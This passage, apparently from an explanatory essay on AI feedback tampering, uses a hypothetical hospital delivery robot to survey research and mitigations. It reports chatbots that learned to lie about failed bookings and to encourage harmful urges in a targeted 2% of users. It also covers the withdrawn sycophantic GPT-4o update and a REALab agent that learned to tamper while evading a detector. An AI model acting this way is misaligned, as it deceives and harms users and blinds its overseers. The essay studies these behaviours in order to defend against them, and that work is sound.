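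The hand did not need to understand what a camera was. Its evaluators were watching closely, and judging it was their only job. A robot that learns from people passing it in a corridor gets much less careful scrutiny.

### Chatbots that lied about bookings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what chatbots learn from approval. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to the model and rated it thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on these ratings.

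In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. They tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to conceal it in several ways. It lied that the booking had succeeded, or kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book. It also questioned whether the user should travel at all, and a user who is talked out of a trip has no reason to complain about the failed booking.

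In another set, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, for example to take drugs. The researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging the urge. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background details in the conversation, even when these details did not describe them as gullible.

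A small minority can be enough because the chatbot can treat people differently. Encouraging the 2% raises its score with them, and behaving well towards everyone else keeps its other scores high. Similarly, a corridor robot that could recognise people who never complain could cut in on only them. If it passes 200 people a day, it might cut in on four of them, and the total number of frowns would barely change.

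To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the behaviour decreased only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, a form of deception the filter was less able to recognise.

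Standard tests mostly missed the problem, partly because they didn't include the kinds of user the chatbot had learned to target. The retrained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all. Adding safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. Testing with randomly sampled users could also miss the problem, since a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible 2%.

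The chatbots' written reasoning revealed more, but it could also mislead. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit, and only rarely gave a harmful motive without any such excuse.

The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for lying to them. But if such people exist, a chatbot can learn to find them through ordinary training, and the problem also appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking result is more realistic than most, because a real customer couldn't see the error either.

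### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this signal is often useful but can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

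Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had used as a reward. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained a robot to reduce frowns and then judged the robot by the number of frowns.

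This is good evidence that approval from real users can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Flattery also only partly resembles suppression. It can win approval for a poor answer, much as an apology can soften someone's reaction to being bumped, but many users may have sincerely enjoyed it.

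### From these cases to a robot

The simulated hand learned from deliberate comparisons, the booking chatbot from simulated users, and ChatGPT partly from buttons that people chose to press. None of these systems was a robot learning from live reactions, so the claim that a corridor robot would learn to suppress reactions is a prediction, though a well-supported one.

The experiments with live faces described earlier were unlikely to reveal the problem. In the live test by Cui and colleagues, the simulated bus could not move out of the observer's sight or affect what the camera recorded. The drawing program that Jaques and colleagues trained on viewers' expressions came closer to revealing it, since viewers may have smiled back at its smiling cats, but people also preferred its new sketches.

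A delivery robot has more opportunity to suppress reactions than either of these systems. When it passes someone, its route determines how much of the robot the person sees and how much of the person's face its camera records. It also makes many trips, so it has plenty of chances during training to find an approach that goes unnoticed.

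## Training and testing against suppression

To make its robot drive carefully instead of hiding its bumps, a hospital can change what the robot gets credit for, change how the software interprets reactions, or collect evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reacting. Each of these still leaves the robot some ways to suppress reactions, so the hospital also needs tests that would reveal suppression.

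### Giving no credit for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political opinions. They train the agent as though its actions couldn't affect opinions, rather than specifying which opinions are good.

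The method needs a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing influences another. For the corridor robot, the diagram might look like this:

```
                ┌──────────────────────────────────┐
                │                                  ▼
driving ───► events ───► recorded reactions ───► reward
   │            x                 ▲
   │            ▼                 │
   └──x──► delicate state ────────┘
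```

Events are what physically happens, such as bumps, stopped beds and deliveries. The delicate state covers people's general attitude to the robot, how readily they show annoyance, and how well the camera can see them. The robot can reduce recorded reactions through events, by not bumping anyone, or through the delicate state, by wearing people down or approaching from behind. A path-specific objective cuts the arrows marked x by calculating the reward as if the delicate state were what it would have been under some default behaviour, so the robot cannot raise its reward by changing that state.

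If the default is careful driving, during which the camera records every reaction, driving fast from behind gets its true score of 4.5 points instead of 6.9. Training then favours careful driving, which scores 5.9.

The result depends on what the designer counts as delicate. If the delicate state included annoyance at being bumped, the robot would lose no reward by bumping people, and training would favour ordinary fast driving. Apologies are hard to classify, because they may repair some of the harm or merely prevent a frown. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that it is often unclear which elements and arrows belong in such a diagram.

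Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea on a simulated agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it takes the long one. But if a random movement knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short route.

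In the second simulation, a system recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the change in users' preferences, and it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed when the agent has no incentive to influence it. Hospital staff may get used to the robot and stop frowning at it, even if the robot gains nothing from this. The software also has to work out what would have happened under the default behaviour. A simulator can calculate this, but in a real corridor the software would have to predict how someone would have reacted to a bump that the camera missed, which requires knowing that the bump happened.

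A simpler version scores the robot with a model of how people reacted before training began. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that using people's initial preferences this way can lock those preferences in. If the hospital later buys wider beds and staff want more room as a result, the robot won't learn about the change. They compared eight objectives for AI systems serving people whose preferences change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

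The hospital can also restrict the robot's actions. If fixed software lets the robot overtake people only where a second camera can see their faces, it can no longer gain by overtaking them in a blind spot. This restriction will make some trips slower, but it doesn't require a correct causal diagram.

### Asking about an action the robot didn't take

In decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks people for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback.

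Suppose the robot can wait for a bed to pass, which a supervisor would rate 6, or cut in while playing a cheerful tune, which she would rate 4 if the tune didn't affect her mood. The tune puts her in a good mood, which adds 3 points to any rating she gives. If she rates what the robot has just done, cutting in gets 7 and waiting gets 6. If instead the robot takes each action half the time and asks her to rate one chosen independently of what it just did, the tune adds an average of 1.5 points to both ratings. Waiting then gets 7.5 and cutting in gets 5.5, which preserves the true difference of 2 points.

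The general argument uses policy gradients, a method that changes an action's probability in proportion to its feedback. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) the honest feedback on it, and *c* the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out. The average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1 after any change, so the distortion cancels out on average. Splitting the last term into a product is valid only because the agent chose *k* independently of the action that caused *c*.

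The proof also assumes that the distortion affects every answer equally, so it would fail if the tune made the supervisor kinder only about cutting in. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering, or interfering with the process that delivers feedback. The agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so it can give itself a better score by moving a block.

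| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident, when it has nothing to gain, and decoupled approval reduced tampering to that rate. Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which scores each action by its likely consequences and trains the agent to look only one step ahead. With Q-learning instead of policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

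The tampering detector's failure suggests that an agent penalised directly for suppression may learn to evade detection. When tested on an agent it had not been used to train, the detector caught every attempt that involved tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of attempts.

Decoupled approval is hard to combine with implicit feedback, because a porter frowns at what the robot did, not at an alternative it considered. The hospital would have to ask staff to judge hypothetical manoeuvres explicitly, which takes time and requires them to imagine the consequences. In REALab, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, over roughly 100 million steps. People would give far fewer and less accurate answers.

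### Judging steps instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also trains an agent to look only one step ahead. Each action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Actual later outcomes don't affect the action's reward, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would work only several steps later.

One test of MONA used a simulated grid in which the agent is meant to push only one block into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a block going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with another block and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that agents given ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of attempts. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

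Heath also tried an overseer that had learned its judgements from data. The best agent trained with it never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may have needed more training. An agent that hardly does anything will also have a low rate of suppression, so a low rate means little unless the robot is delivering its samples.

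The overseer must judge whether a plan seems good without waiting to see how it turns out. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA didn't. When the overseer's approval instead came from having a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the copy's decision, the hints returned.

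For a robot that learns from reactions, this means that a frown can count against the step that provoked it, but the estimate of later usefulness has to come from another source. Suppose the robot waits round a corner until a nurse leaves, then cuts in on a patient. With MONA, the lack of a frown at the end doesn't reinforce the waiting. But if the robot is already behind a porter, bumping him takes a single step, and a missed reaction still makes that step look better. The robot will have constant opportunities like this in a busy corridor, where it will keep coming across people who are facing away. The approval-trained agents in REALab also took such opportunities without seeking them, since they didn't go looking for the blocks but tampered when they came across them.

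Carroll and colleagues found that making a system look less far ahead can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. In one of their examples, showing a man conspiracy theories loses the system 100 points at first, but earns it 100 points each time once he believes them, so a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start.

Judging steps also takes more work. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared language models trained on final answers with models trained on worked solutions. The worked solutions required hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) per question, while a final answer required one to four. The two groups of models had similar error rates on final answers (23.5% and 22.3%). Among correct answers, 19.8% from the models trained on final answers had faulty reasoning,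 compared with 11.4% from those trained on worked solutions. Raters disagreed enough to make the size of this gap uncertain. Uesato and colleagues argue that judging steps also removes the incentive to tamper, but they didn't test this.

### Modelling what people could see

Software can also correct for what people failed to see. Lang and colleagues prove that training on feedback from people who saw only part of what happened can reward behaviour that only looks good. They then analyse what happens if the software has accurate information about what each person saw and believed.

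Suppose a nurse rates the robot's trips. She gives a trip without a bump 7.5 points when it passes her desk. She can't see round the corner, but believes that 30% of trips there involve a bump, and she gives those trips 4.5 points. Software that ignores her view would conclude that trips round the corner are worth 4.5 points whether or not the robot bumps anyone. Software that knows her belief can work out the value *b* that she puts on a trip with a bump:

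0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3*b* = 4.5, so *b* = −2.5.

A bump therefore makes a trip 10 points worse. If the software wrongly assumed that she believed 25% of trips involved a bump, it would estimate the loss at 12 points, which is still useful.

If she rates only trips round the corner, the software can learn only the weighted average, 4.5, however many of these trips she rates. The true values, 7.5 for a trip without a bump and −2.5 for a trip with one, give this average, but so do 0 and 15. A robot trained on the second pair would try to bump people.

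Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. People's choices depend only on **B***G*, where **B** is a table of what people believe after each observation and *G* is the true return. The software therefore can't distinguish *G* from *G* + *G*′ if **B***G*′ = 0, meaning that the differences cancel out in everything people might believe. If only *G*′ = 0 meets this condition, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about people's beliefs then cause only small errors in the estimated return.

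The choices are enough to recover the true return in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example, but not in their CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. A return that gives an enormous value to success with errors suppressed therefore fits the feedback as well as the true return. They tested two versions of each example with a simulated person. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four. Training that accounted for the person's view found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

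No one can list a porter's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling his beliefs about a few features instead, such as whether the robot gave way or touched the bed. For example, if people praised the simulated robot hand because they believed it had grasped the object, the software should credit grasping and not hovering in front of the camera. Lang and Forré suggest estimating such beliefs with large pretrained models, but their paper is purely theoretical.

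Estimating the beliefs of strangers will be difficult. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of what observers infer about learning agents, notes that people often base their feedback to robots on a misinterpretation of the robot's behaviour.

### Adding evidence that doesn't depend on a frown

A pressure-sensitive bumper can register a bump even if nobody reacts, but not a bed that had to stop for the robot. The robot might also learn to brush past people with a side that has no sensor. If the bumper replaced reactions completely, nothing in the robot's feedback would discourage it from stopping a centimetre from someone's legs.

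Delayed outcomes, such as injury reports, late samples, or complaints that arrive a week later, can show the hospital harm that wasn't obvious at the time. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots that give shopping advice. The evaluator sees a simulation of how the decision turned out before giving feedback, so the chatbot gains less by making a bad choice sound attractive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object that feedback on outcomes can reward multi-step tricks. A late complaint can correct the reward a corridor robot got for a polite smile, but a robot trained on complaint totals over several months may also learn to discourage complaints. It is safer to use delayed outcomes to check and correct the judgements of individual manoeuvres than to train the robot on the totals.

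Private surveys can reach people who would not frown at the robot or criticise it in front of a manager. A hospital could survey randomly chosen passers-by out of the robot's sight and show managers only the totals. But a survey can't reveal a bump caused by the robot if the person blamed it on a bad floor.

Audits can find such bumps. Suppose auditors review ceiling-camera footage of randomly chosen trips. They find every bump on those trips, and deduct the usual 10 points for each one that the robot's own camera missed. Driving fast from behind causes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 unrecorded bumps per trip. If the auditors review a share *a* of the trips, its score is

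6.9 − 2.4*a*.

Careful driving scores 5.9, so it wins only if *a* is above 1/2.4, or about 42%. If the auditors miss half of the bumps, they have to review about 83% of trips for careful driving to win.

With only 10% of trips reviewed, the deduction would have to be about 4.2 times as large, or 42 points a bump, for careful driving to score highest. A deduction of 100 points would make the scores correct on average, as dividing by the propensity does, but they would be similarly noisy. The auditors would find an unrecorded bump in about one of every 42 trips from behind, so the robot would usually be rewarded for suppression and occasionally lose many points.

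The hospital should wait until trips have finished before choosing which ones to audit, so that the robot can't behave differently on them. The ceiling cameras also need to cover the whole route, or training may favour bumping people where no camera can see.

Path-specific objectives, decoupled approval, MONA and the method of Lang and colleagues have been tested by their inventors in software but not on a physical robot. Bumpers, surveys and audits need no new learning algorithm, so a hospital could add them to an existing robot. However, the arithmetic above does not show how well they would work there.

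### Testing for suppression

The hospital should keep its tests separate from training, since an agent trained against a detector can learn to evade it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. But if engineers keep adjusting the robot until it passes, they are in effect training it against the detector, so the final check should use measurements the engineers haven't seen.

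| Test | Result that signals suppression | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the robot pass a padded dummy with and without an onlooker | It bumps the dummy more often, or passes closer, when nobody is watching | The onlooker narrows the corridor, so the robot slows down |
| Train on faces but keep voices out of training | Frowns become rarer, but spoken complaints don't | People have got used to the robot, or more of them are wearing masks |
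| Plot recorded reactions against independently measured harm | Reactions fall while harm stays the same | Bumps have become gentler, people are resigned to them, or the camera is faulty |
| Compare where and whom the robot passes closely before and after training | Close passes shift to blind spots, quiet places or people who rarely complain | The delivery schedule has changed, or quiet routes are safer |
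| Ask passers-by afterwards | As many people are bothered as before, but fewer reactions are recorded | People are answering from memory or out of politeness, or dislike robots in general |

None of these results alone proves suppression. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's tampering and performance with a baseline agent's, because interference can be accidental. The hospital could run the same tests on a version of the robot trained without a penalty for reactions. If that version also passes most people from behind, the corridor's layout is a more likely explanation than suppression.

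Only the onlooker should differ between trials. In the loan experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, which showed that it was using nationality. In the corridor, engineers can replace the onlooker with a trolley of the same width. If the robot slows down just as much for the trolley, it is responding to the lack of space. A robot that bumps the dummy on 30% of unwatched trips has less than a 0.1% chance of completing 20 such trips without a bump, but detecting a rise in the bump rate from 1% to 3% would take about 760 trips in each condition.

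Voices are a useful channel to leave out of training because people can complain aloud whichever way they are facing. Before training, the hospital should check that frowns and spoken complaints rise and fall together. Engineers also must not use the voice recordings to choose between versions of the software, or the robot's behaviour will gradually adapt to them too.

**Comparing reactions with harm.** A bumper and the ceiling cameras can measure harm. If a robot is improving, both harm and recorded reactions fall towards zero. If it has only learned to approach people from behind, only the recorded reactions fall. In a programming test of MONA, a language model wrote its own tests and then the code to pass them. Ordinary training raised the model's measured reward, but its code did badly on separate tests that it hadn't written. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better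 code.

If reactions fall but harm doesn't, engineers can replay old recordings through the current software to check whether the detector has changed. They can also compare newcomers with regular staff. If newcomers react as much as earlier newcomers did, habituation among staff is the likelier explanation. A robot that hides its bumps should get fewer recorded reactions from both groups.

The hospital should count harm per person the robot meets as well as per trip. If the robot takes a quiet corridor and bumps fewer people because fewer are there, bumps per trip will fall but bumps per person won't. That may be a sensible route. Suppression is more likely if bumps per person rise where the camera records least. The test should include extra trips past small groups, such as patients on one ward, because an overall average can hide bad treatment of a few people.

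Someone other than the robot should interview passers-by, first asking whether they noticed it. Suppose that before training, 20 of 200 passers-by say the robot bothered them, and that after training, recorded reactions fall by three-quarters. If the robot bothered people that much less, only about 5 of the next 200 should say it bothered them. If 20 still do, the fall in reactions is misleading. Interviewers should also stand at the stairs, where they may meet people who are avoiding the robot.
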